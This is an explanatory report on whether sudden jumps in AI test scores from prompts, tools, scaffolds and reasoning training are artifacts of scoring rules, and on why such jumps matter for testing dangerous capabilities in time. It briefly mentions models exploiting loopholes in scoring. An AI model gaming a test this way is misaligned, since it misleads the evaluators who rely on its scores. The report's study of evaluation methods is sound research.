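# Sudden AI capability gains from prompting, tools, scaffolds and reasoning training, and whether the metric-artifact argument covers them

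## What AI tests measure and why sudden gains are disputed

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers and outside testers measure what a model can do by scoring it on tasks such as sums, exam questions, programming jobs and games. Scores usually rise when a developer trains a bigger model, but they can also rise steeply while the model stays the same. GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model from OpenAI, scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games when run in the test's standard program and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

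The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI with contributions from more than 100 experts, found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from work done after a model's initial training and from extra computation at the time of use, neither of which requires a bigger model. Larger training runs still helped.

### How developers build a language model

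A model handles text in tokens, which are chunks the size of a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a string of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A surrounding program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the string and runs the model again. Repeating these steps produces everything the model writes.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of its network influences the next. Leading models have billions or trillions of them. Researchers often use "weights" interchangeably with "parameters", which also include a few other learned numbers. The weights change during training and stay fixed during ordinary use.

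Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token in passages from an enormous corpus, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time to make the correct token slightly more probable. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Post-training is all later training of the same weights. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, some procedure rewards the good ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests.

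Scale and inference compute are easy to confuse because both involve computing power. Scale is the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation used in pretraining. Researchers count that computation in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering. Each new token requires another pass through the weights, so inference compute grows when the model writes a longer chain of reasoning before its answer or makes several attempts at the same problem. A developer fixes a model's scale before release, but anyone who pays for more tokens can raise the inference compute afterwards.

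### A score belongs to a system

A model's weights need a program to feed them text and act on the output, so Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes an AI agent, a system that takes actions and responds to the results, as a language model plus a harness. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the program around a model that feeds it context, runs its tools, keeps its notes and determines when to stop.

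So a test score describes the combination of a model's weights, the prompt (the instructions and any worked examples), the tools (perhaps a calculator, a web browser or a command line), the scaffold, and a budget of tokens, time or money. OpenAI makes the same point about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. It says that besides the model, benchmarks measure choices about settings, harness design and prompting that readers of the results rarely see.

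Ingredients other than the model's weights can lower a score for reasons that have little to do with ability. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, gives examples in its guidelines for testers. A bug in the scaffold may cut off part of the task instructions, the model may submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused, or it may refuse on ethical grounds, a habit that a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove. METR calls these failures spurious and tells testers to fix or discount them. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept, have no obvious remedy. A third class falls in between, where an easy fix for one task may do harm on another. For example, carefully checking every step helps until it uses up the budget.

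METR acknowledges that the sorting takes judgement. It based the categories on its experience of testing models and had not confirmed by experiment that they are natural groupings or behave as expected. A failure that seems to reflect a real limit this year may later turn out to have been caused by a missing tool.

Researchers call getting a model to show what it can do elicitation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the aim as unlocking or enhancing abilities that are latent in a model after training. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to tools, choosing the best of several candidate answers, scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. METR also counts fine-tuning as elicitation. This report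 uses the term broadly, to cover prompts, tools, scaffolds, thinking time and post-training.

The elicitation gap is then the difference between the score a model gets in one setup and the score it would get in the best one. In symbols, take a single pretrained model and let S(e) be its score in setup e. The gap for that setup is

gap(e) = max S(e′) − S(e),

where the maximum runs over every setup e′ that someone could realistically build. The trouble is the maximum. Nobody can try every prompt and every scaffold, so testers only ever know the best score found so far, and the true gap may be larger than the one they measure.

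A high score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. It is fairly good evidence that the system has the ability, provided that the answers did not leak into the training data and the model did not exploit a loophole in the scoring. A low score only shows that one particular setup failed. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous, because performance depends so much on the prompt and the test examples. They also describe a separate problem, the "evaluation gap", which is the mismatch between test results and behaviour in the real world, where systems often do worse than their benchmark scores suggest. A single test can understate what the model could do in a better setup and also overstate how useful it would be in an office.

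The most important distinction among advances that raise scores without new pretraining is whether they change the model's weights. Better prompts, tools, scaffolds and longer thinking time leave the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning for reasoning keeps the pretraining scale fixed but changes the weights, by training an already pretrained model to work through problems at length. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* groups methods of improving a model after training as "post-training enhancements", which makes sense for questions of cost but can mislead about cause. If a model suddenly scores higher with the same weights, some of what the task required was arguably in them already. That inference is weaker after reinforcement learning, because the training may have added something.

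The division also affects who can produce a gain. Any customer can write a new prompt, and many can build a scaffold. Changing the weights requires access to them, which the developer has and outsiders can get if the weights are published or stolen. In practice, the two kinds of gain occur together. A reasoning model's results come partly from reinforcement learning and partly from the long chains of thought it then writes, and published scores rarely separate the two.

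### Emergent abilities

The best-known debate about sudden gains began with gains that appeared as models grew larger. In 2022, 450 researchers published BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks for language models. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that performance on most of the tasks improved smoothly with model size, but on others it stayed near zero over a wide range of sizes and then jumped.

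In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called these leaps emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. As models grow, performance stays near random guessing until some threshold, then climbs well above it. They added that nobody could have predicted the climb by extending the flat part of the curve. One example is an arithmetic test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations of training, and Google's LaMDA models did the same until 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations. Past those points, both families scored sharply above chance.

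The two families crossed the threshold at different sizes, and Wei and colleagues noted that the threshold is not a fixed property of the ability. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not, possibly because of better training data and differences in design. Scale can also be measured in more than one way. Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, but used about the same training compute.

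According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), this definition remains the most used in the academic literature, though the field has no consensus on what emergence means. Some researchers would reserve the word for cases where the network has reorganised itself internally, so that a simpler mechanism explains its behaviour. A jump on a chart is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of emergence. But Berti and colleagues observe that the main dispute is about the charts, where critics argue that many of the jumps are an artifact of a scoring rule that hides smooth improvement.

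### Why sharpness matters for risk

Much of the interest in this quarrel comes from people who worry about catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and their reason is warning time. Suppose a developer tests each new model on tasks related to building a biological weapon, and has promised stronger safeguards once scores pass 50%. If successive models score 5%, 15% and 30%, the developer can see the threshold coming and prepare. If they score 0%, 0% and then 60%, the earlier tests gave no hint, and the developer has a dangerous model on its hands before the safeguards exist. (The numbers are invented, but the promises are not: Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 setting out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.)

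Safety teams need advance notice of new capabilities, and sharp jumps are worrying because they usually take it away. A sharp jump does little harm to planning if some other measurement predicts it. Even a smooth climb can catch a team unprepared if it runs from harmless to dangerous between one round of testing and the next, or if it shows up only on a measure that nobody was tracking. Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, put the question to Quanta Magazine this way: "How do we not get surprised by the next generation of models?"

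Gains from elicitation raise the same worry about the current generation of models. When an ability arrives with a larger model, the developer has a new model to test before release. A better prompt or scaffold may bring out new abilities in a model that passed its tests months earlier and that millions of people already use. In a companion report to its guidelines, METR (2024) recommends that evaluators add a safety margin because dangerous abilities could grow through the developer's own improvements before the next evaluation, or through the efforts of malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights. The size of the margin should depend on how large and abrupt such gains tend to be.

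Discussions of emergence often fail to separate unexpected gains that arise during training from those that come from using a model differently. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define emergent capabilities as ones that arise unexpectedly during training, but their main example of a sudden jump came from a change of prompt. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people told them to work step by step, instead of improving gradually as they grew. The critics' argument about scoring rules concerned how performance changes with scale, and changing the prompt doesn't change a model's scale.

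A model's scores can jump without new pretraining when someone finds a better prompt, tool, scaffold or course of reinforcement learning. Can the argument about scoring rules explain these jumps? Where it can't, are the jumps large and abrupt enough that tests would fail to catch dangerous abilities in time?

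## The argument that sudden abilities come from the scoring rule

A year after Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, the Stanford computer scientists Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these abilities look sudden because of the metric, the rule for turning a model's outputs into a score. On their account, a model's underlying performance improves smoothly with size, but a harsh scoring rule makes the improvement look abrupt. According to Berti and colleagues, the BIG-bench team had already noticed that some leaps vanished under metrics that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues added a mathematical model and testable predictions.

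### How smooth improvement turns into a jump

The argument starts from the loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Average loss falls smoothly as models grow, usually close to a power law, and researchers have seen this so often that they call it a scaling law. Schaeffer and colleagues write the loss per token of a model with N parameters as

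loss(N) = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one, so the loss shrinks as N grows. Undoing the logarithm gives the chance that the model picks the correct token:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N)).

This chance climbs smoothly towards 1. The power law is only for illustration, and the argument doesn't need that exact formula.

Now suppose the model has to produce an answer of L tokens, such as the digits of a sum, and the tester gives one point if every token is right and nothing otherwise. If each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

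accuracy ≈ p^L.

A gentler tester could count the mistakes instead. Token edit distance is the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Leaving aside additions and deletions, its expected value is

edit distance ≈ L(1 − p).

For answers of five tokens, the two metrics give very different pictures of the same models:

| Chance of a correct token, p | Accuracy, p⁵ | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
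|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 removes 1.5 mistakes per answer and raises accuracy by three percentage points. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 removes another 1.5 mistakes but raises accuracy by 30 points. The effect is larger for longer answers. On 20-token answers, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time has an accuracy of about 1%, while one that gets each token right 95% of the time reaches 36%.

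*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* acknowledges that the tokens of an answer are not independent (a dropped carry can make more than one digit wrong) and that error rates vary from token to token. The paper defends the approximation by pointing out that the resulting curves look like the published ones.

Multiple-choice grading can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. BIG-bench's multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. Suppose that on a question with two options, a small model puts 45% on the correct one and a larger model puts 55%. The grade rises from 0 to 1, but the Brier score, which for two outcomes is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the correct option, only improves from 0.30 to 0.20 (lower is better). The score on a whole test will jump this way only if many of its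 questions switch from wrong to right at about the same model size.

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute apparent sharpness mainly to the distorting metric, but they also identify two sampling problems. The first is too few test questions. A model with p = 0.2 gets about one five-token answer in 3,000 exactly right, so it will almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test, and a tester may conclude that it can't do the task at all. The second is too few large models. The GPT-3 family had four sizes available for testing, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. No model falls in the 26-fold gap between the largest two, so a chart joins them with a single line even if improvement between those sizes would have been gradual.

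### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first tests its explanation on GPT-3, whose arithmetic was among the most prominent examples of emergence. The four models in the family were asked to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy rose suddenly as the models got larger. When the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, the improvement was steady, so only the metric could account for the difference.

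They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models had above-chance accuracy. As answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict.

For other model families, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely on published results. Possible emergent abilities appeared under at most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. In a list that Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. The paper argues that if emergence belonged to the models, it should appear under any reasonable metric. It then took tasks on which the LaMDA models had improved suddenly under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the sudden improvements disappeared.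 The paper also warns that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some sharp-looking curves might appear by chance.

In their last test, they deliberately produced apparent emergence in networks that process images, where nobody had reported it. Small networks compressed photographs and reconstructed them, with an error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then scored the networks by the share of images whose error fell below a cutoff, and for some cutoffs the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar results with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly. These tests show only that a metric can create a jump; the evidence that metrics created the jumps in language models comes from the arithmetic and the BIG-bench analysis.

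### What the claim covers

Schaeffer and colleagues limited their claim to how different metrics score the same fixed outputs from a particular model family on a particular task. They defined emergent abilities as sharp and unpredictable changes in outputs "as a function of model scale". Their experiments varied model size, so they did not test whether the same mathematics applies when a model stays the same size and gets a better prompt or tool.

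"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concludes that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but it does not deny that language models can have such abilities. It discusses a rival theory in which the power law itself has a break, so that performance follows one curve up to some size and a different one afterwards, and allows that both explanations could be true of different abilities. The researchers lacked access to several of the models at issue, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla.

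A "smooth" improvement, in the sense used here, can still be steep. Accuracy in the worked example rises from 3% to 77%, and a person who needs the exact answer will notice. The argument is that such a climb doesn't require a fundamental change in the model and could have been predicted.

### When only the right answer counts

In a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei replied that exact match is what people care about for many tasks. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei argued that giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would not help test whether the model can add.

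Berti and colleagues make the same objection to token edit distance. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 is only one token edit away from the correct answer but wrong by 7,000. This is a good reason not to measure arithmetic by edit distance. It is a weaker objection to the explanation, because a metric that measures arithmetical skill poorly can still show that the model was getting more digits right all along.

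Their other criticisms bear more directly on the evidence. Some of the GPT-3 curves look irregular even under edit distance, and the paper includes no error bounds or statistical tests for the fit between its model and the data. (With only four models, it would be hard to show whether a curve is smooth.) The paper's plots of accuracy on the larger test sets use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% looks modest.

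Berti and colleagues also object to the cutoff in the BIG-bench analysis. The emergence score is the range of a model family's results divided by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. They say Schaeffer and colleagues counted only scores above 100, whereas Berti and colleagues would also consider scores between 20 and 100. But their own example of a discontinuous jump, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, has an emergence score of only 8.5, which is below both cutoffs. With so few models, the score seems a poor detector of jumps at either cutoff. The hand-annotated list does not depend on the score.

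Wei's more consequential objection was that he had seen no substantial evidence that any smoothly improving substitute metric could predict when exact-match scores would rise, though he agreed that such a metric would be very valuable. In their original study, he and his colleagues had found that loss on a task could improve while accuracy stayed near chance, but this had not enabled them to forecast the later jump from the smaller models. In Quanta Magazine, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly called these abilities "still unpredictable" in the sense that the Stanford paper doesn't explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when.

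In principle, the next model's accuracy can be forecast by estimating its p and raising it to the power L. But small errors in p become large errors in accuracy. For an answer of 100 tokens, p = 0.98 gives an accuracy of 13% and p = 0.99 gives 37%.

In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once the height gets close to a metre. Barak agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues up to this point, but adds that many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, are long chains of hurdles in which one failure can derail the whole attempt. People often don't know how to break such a task into simpler parts until someone has solved it. So even a forecaster who can predict a model's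 loss precisely may be unable to say which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute could not. It is easy to find a quantity that improves smoothly for digit-by-digit addition, but nobody may know what to measure for proving a theorem or breaking into a computer network.

### A tipping point in pretraining loss

Much of this criticism would stand even if there were a smooth improvement beneath every jump, but Wei doubted that there always is. He pointed out that even the loss has a large kink on a task that involves writing words in the phonetic alphabet. Berti and colleagues list three more tasks, including translation between French and English, that show jumps under continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion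 parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. They plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size, because loss reflects both how large a model is and how much data it has seen. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so two models with the same loss did about equally well.

On eight of the test sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until loss had dropped to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU (four-option exam questions, on which guessing scores 25%), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

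Du and colleagues then repeated the analysis of MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability on the correct option and the Brier score, and found the turning point in the same place. The Brier score did improve somewhat before the threshold, but they argue that this early improvement did not reflect any ability to answer the questions. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75. The second score is better, although neither model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model has begun to do so, and the models did not reach that level until their loss had passed the threshold.

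Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing on the four tasks shown, and the smooth curve mostly reflects smaller models becoming less overconfident in their guesses. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets this as shifting the debate from whether a metric is continuous to how its values compare with the task's baseline.

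This is the strongest evidence against a purely metric-based explanation, but it shows a bend in the curve rather than a jump. Du and colleagues found that scores stay flat up to the threshold and then climb gradually. The rise can't be predicted from the flat stretch, which fits the unpredictability in Wei and colleagues' definition, but much of the sharpness is missing. Du and colleagues also ran the continuous metrics only on the two multiple-choice exams. They scored the mathematics problems only by exact match, although the formula p^L applies most naturally to those problems because their answers are several tokens long.

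The threshold also needs explaining. Berti and colleagues point out that the link between loss and ability is a correlation, and describe an experiment in which it did not hold. Elhady and colleagues (2025) further trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in a new language, one on that language alone and the other on a mixture that was one-fifth English. The copies ended with almost identical loss in the new language but differed by up to seven percentage points on multiple-choice tests. In Basque, the copy trained with some English jumped by eight points within 2,000 training steps, while the other never made a similar jump. Du and colleagues had cautioned that losses are not directly comparable between models trained on different text.

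### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Most charts of emergence show one model at each size, because training a large model many times would cost too much. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined the variation between training runs that these charts leave out. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce models that perform differently.

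Zhao and colleagues trained very small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of models that had learned a general method and one of models that had not, with few in between. A plot of one model per size could therefore show a nearly straight line or a sudden jump, depending on which cluster each model came from. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, which mostly explains why the most common result jumped from failure to success.

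The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the largest loss on any token of the answer, which changes smoothly if the model's probabilities do. So each model's success or failure was real, even though the average over many models changed smoothly. This is a problem for both sides of the debate, because a softer metric doesn't remove the split, and the size at which a single published curve jumps may not be the size at which the ability becomes possible. In the addition task, successes first appeared abruptly once the models had three layers or a certain minimum width, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

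The evidence is weaker for models that people use. Zhao and colleagues lacked the resources to train large models from scratch 80 times, so they took the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, randomized its last attention layer and its output layer, and retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions with 80 different seeds. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% nearly all reached at least the level of guessing. A version three times larger reached that level consistently with only 10%. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss and was statistically significant. But the lower group scored near 0%, worse than guessing, because those models failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so much of what emerged was the ability to use that format.

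### What is still in dispute

Hardly anyone now denies that a scoring rule can create an apparent jump in ability. The open questions are how many reported jumps it explains, and whether abilities become predictable once the distortion is removed. Some of the most telling evidence on predictability comes from Schaeffer himself. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed individual questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks through each step of the scoring, in five families of models. It started with the log probability of the correct answer among everything the model might have written. On one science exam, this quantity tracked training compute closely for about 90% of questions. The figure fell to 40% when the probabilities were rescaled to cover only the listed options. Converting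 the result to a Brier score made little further difference, but converting it to accuracy lowered the figure again.

The wrong options make multiple-choice scores hard to predict. If a growing model doubles the probability of the right answer from 1% to 2%, but its probability for the one wrong option rises from 0.5% to 3%, the right answer's share of their combined probability falls from 67% to 40%, and the model now gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher would have to forecast the probability of every wrong option too. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics such as the Brier score are "insufficient for recovering predictability". Using the Brier score had removed LaMDA's leaps in 2023, so a metric can make a curve look smooth without making it possible to extrapolate.

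Later surveys also find that task performance often changes unpredictably with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. Only some of the other 28 showed the sudden breakthroughs that count as emergence. The rest got worse with scale, rose and fell, or were too noisy to show a trend. Small experimental choices also mattered. Two research teams trained models on the same text and tested them on the same common-sense questions, but one found a clean trend and the other found a curve that changed direction. Their setups differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

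By contrast, a large statistical study found no sudden jumps in ability. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed public results on 12 benchmarks for two sets of models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. Performance changed continuously on every benchmark, though some curves dipped or flattened. This suggests that a few flagship models have made sudden jumps seem more common than they are. However, pooling thousands of models can also hide real thresholds. GPT-3 and LaMDA began to do arithmetic at very different sizes, and an average over many such families would rise gradually even if each one had improved suddenly.

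*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, reports sharp transitions in a controlled experiment. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and measured how many of the facts models learned. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies, the models learned almost none, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Berti and colleagues stress that the transition also appears in the loss, a continuous metric. Gu and colleagues attribute it to limited capacity. A small model reduces its loss most by using its capacity on ordinary web text, and the biographies become worth learning only once a model has capacity to spare. If this is right, the overall loss can improve smoothly even when there is a real jump in one kind of knowledge.

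The most recent work falls between these positions. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) conclude that careful metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it. They accept that models with the same loss have the same abilities if their pretraining data are the same. This fits the findings of Du and colleagues and is consistent with the Basque result, where the data differed. But knowing that two models will have the same abilities isn't enough to predict what those abilities will be. They also identify a source of confusion unrelated to scoring, which is that small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law in the loss, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Some of the disorder in earlier comparisons of small and large models may therefore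 come from poorly tuned small models.

Other researchers hope to find the missing early signal inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of attempts to work out how models compute their answers, describes a small network that first memorised its training examples and slowly built a general method alongside. Its performance on new examples jumped only when the general method became dominant and the memorised answers faded. Measuring the general method as it developed would have given a warning that the test scores did not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for such internal measures, changing the metric, varying the prompts and separating easy questions from hard ones before calling an ability emergent. Researchers have begun to find internal mechanisms for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 on Wei's list remain untested, according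 to Berti and colleagues.

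## Whether gains at fixed scale fall outside that argument

A better prompt or a new tool can raise a model's score without changing its scale. Schaeffer and colleagues did not show that gains of this kind are artifacts of the scoring rule, but the arithmetic behind their argument applies to any small improvement, whether it comes from a bigger model or a better prompt.

### Jumps along different axes

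A score jumps along an axis if a small move along that axis changes the score much more than similar moves do elsewhere. Researchers need scores at several points, preferably close together, to show a jump. A score that jumps along one axis may change gradually along another.

Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of programming tasks, then 60% after a company releases a new scaffold. A chart of scores against scale would show both results at the same model size, with no curve between them to call smooth or sudden. A chart of scores against calendar time would show a jump at the release. If the old scaffold made one attempt at each task, while the new one makes eight and keeps one that passes a check, the two results could be the ends of a curve that rises steadily with inference compute.

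Gains from reinforcement learning can be plotted against the compute a developer spends on it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved against the logarithm of that compute. The curve rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling. A customer who compares the model before this training with the released version sees only two points, with a large gap between them. The fits mostly leave out the first 1,500 or so GPU-hours, because including them makes the fits less stable, so they are weak evidence about how the gains begin. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives similar curves from a simplified theory of how training shifts a model between strategies. It reports that a curve fitted early in training predicted later scores well in some cases and poorly in others,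 depending on the training problems and the subject of the test.

The presence or absence of a technique is the least informative axis because it has only two points, so any difference in score looks like a step. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without its earlier reasoning preserved and 99.9% on the same games with it preserved. The gain was large, but the two scores don't show whether preserving half of the reasoning would have produced a score in between.

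Researchers can sometimes measure how complex a scaffold is instead of recording only whether there is one. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, proposes plotting success against scaffold complexity, measured by lines of code, number of tools or some mixture of features. The expected curve starts at a floor, where an agent without a loop or any tools can't operate at all, then rises steeply as developers add a few basics, such as a command line and a way to read and write files, and then levels off. The study offers this as an intuition for others to test. Even if it is right, the steep rise comes with the first tools, so a finer axis might make the gain more gradual but still leave it large.

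The right axis for measuring progress depends on the purpose. Historians of technology, for example, measure an advance by the number of years of earlier progress it was worth. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps relative to computation, research effort and data, but makes no such assumption about calendar time. If AI systems take over much of the research, capabilities could grow gradually per unit of research effort and still change enormously within a few months. A safety team with a month to test a new scaffold needs to know how much capabilities could change in that month, even if progress is gradual by other measures.

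### The claim in premises

A little notation makes the disagreement easier to see. Write a score as

score = m(o(N, e)),

where N is the model's scale, e is the setup (prompt, tools, scaffold, thinking time and any post-training), o is the set of outputs that result, and m is the metric that turns them into a number. Schaeffer and colleagues kept e fixed, took outputs from models with different N, and compared one m with another. Someone who discovers a better prompt keeps N and m fixed and changes e. The claim that gains at fixed scale fall outside the metric-artifact argument then runs as follows:

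1. The metric-artifact argument re-scores fixed outputs from models of different scale, and shows that some jumps along the scale axis disappear under another metric.
2. Elicitation changes the outputs while scale stays fixed.
3. So the metric-artifact argument has not shown that gains from elicitation are artifacts.

The first premise is fair to Schaeffer and colleagues, who limited their claim to fixed outputs and compared only models of different sizes. Other research has the same limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that many academic studies of emergence hold the scaffold fixed to isolate the effect of scale, and that including better scaffolds and post-training might suggest larger jumps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares scaffolds on a test for general-purpose assistants, finds that earlier work on agents also tended to treat the scaffold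 as part of the experimental setup rather than vary it.

The second premise is true by definition if scale covers only pretraining. But if scale includes all training compute, reinforcement learning increases a model's scale, and the metric-artifact argument could then apply to the resulting gains.

Under that definition, gains at fixed scale fall outside the metric-artifact argument. This doesn't show that the gains are real jumps, because an all-or-nothing score can also exaggerate improvements that don't come from scale.

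In practice, e and N often change together. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and did less for the others. A chart that appears to compare models may therefore also reflect differences in elicitation, and a jump in the chart could come from either the model or the elicitation.

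### Small improvements on long tasks

The formula p^L converts the chance of getting each part right into the chance of getting everything right, and N doesn't appear in it. If a task has 50 steps that must all be correct, a model that gets each step right with probability 0.97 succeeds on 0.97⁵⁰ = 22% of attempts. If clearer instructions raise that probability to 0.99, the model succeeds on 0.99⁵⁰ = 61%. The model was already doing nearly every step correctly, and the expected number of wrong steps has only fallen from 1.5 to 0.5 out of 50. But success has nearly tripled, and a tester who saw only the two success rates might think the instructions had unlocked a new ability.

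The size of the apparent jump depends heavily on the length of the task:

| Steps in the task | Success at 0.97 per step | Success at 0.99 per step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 95% | 9 points |
| 50 | 22% | 61% | 39 points |
| 500 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | under 1 point |

The same instructions appear helpful on the short tasks, very helpful on the medium ones and useless on the long ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, the score would rise from 36% to 52%. A developer who ran only the 500-step tasks would see almost no effect from this improvement, but would then see the score jump to 61% if another improvement raised reliability to 0.999.

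The main objection to treating gains at fixed scale as real jumps is that an all-or-nothing score magnifies a small improvement, whatever caused it. If "real" means that the model has changed abruptly in some deeper way, the rise from 22% to 61% is no evidence of a real jump.

Still, two percentage points of step accuracy is not the only reasonable way to describe the improvement. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ask instead how long a task a model can complete before its success rate drops to some level s. With constant reliability p and no correction of errors, the answer is

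H = ln(s) / ln(p).

At a 50% success rate, H is about 23 steps when p = 0.97 and 69 steps when p = 0.99, so cutting the error rate to a third triples the length of task the model can complete. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can create an illusion of slowing progress, because gains that look negligible on a single step add up over a long task. H is also a continuous measure, and it improves substantially.

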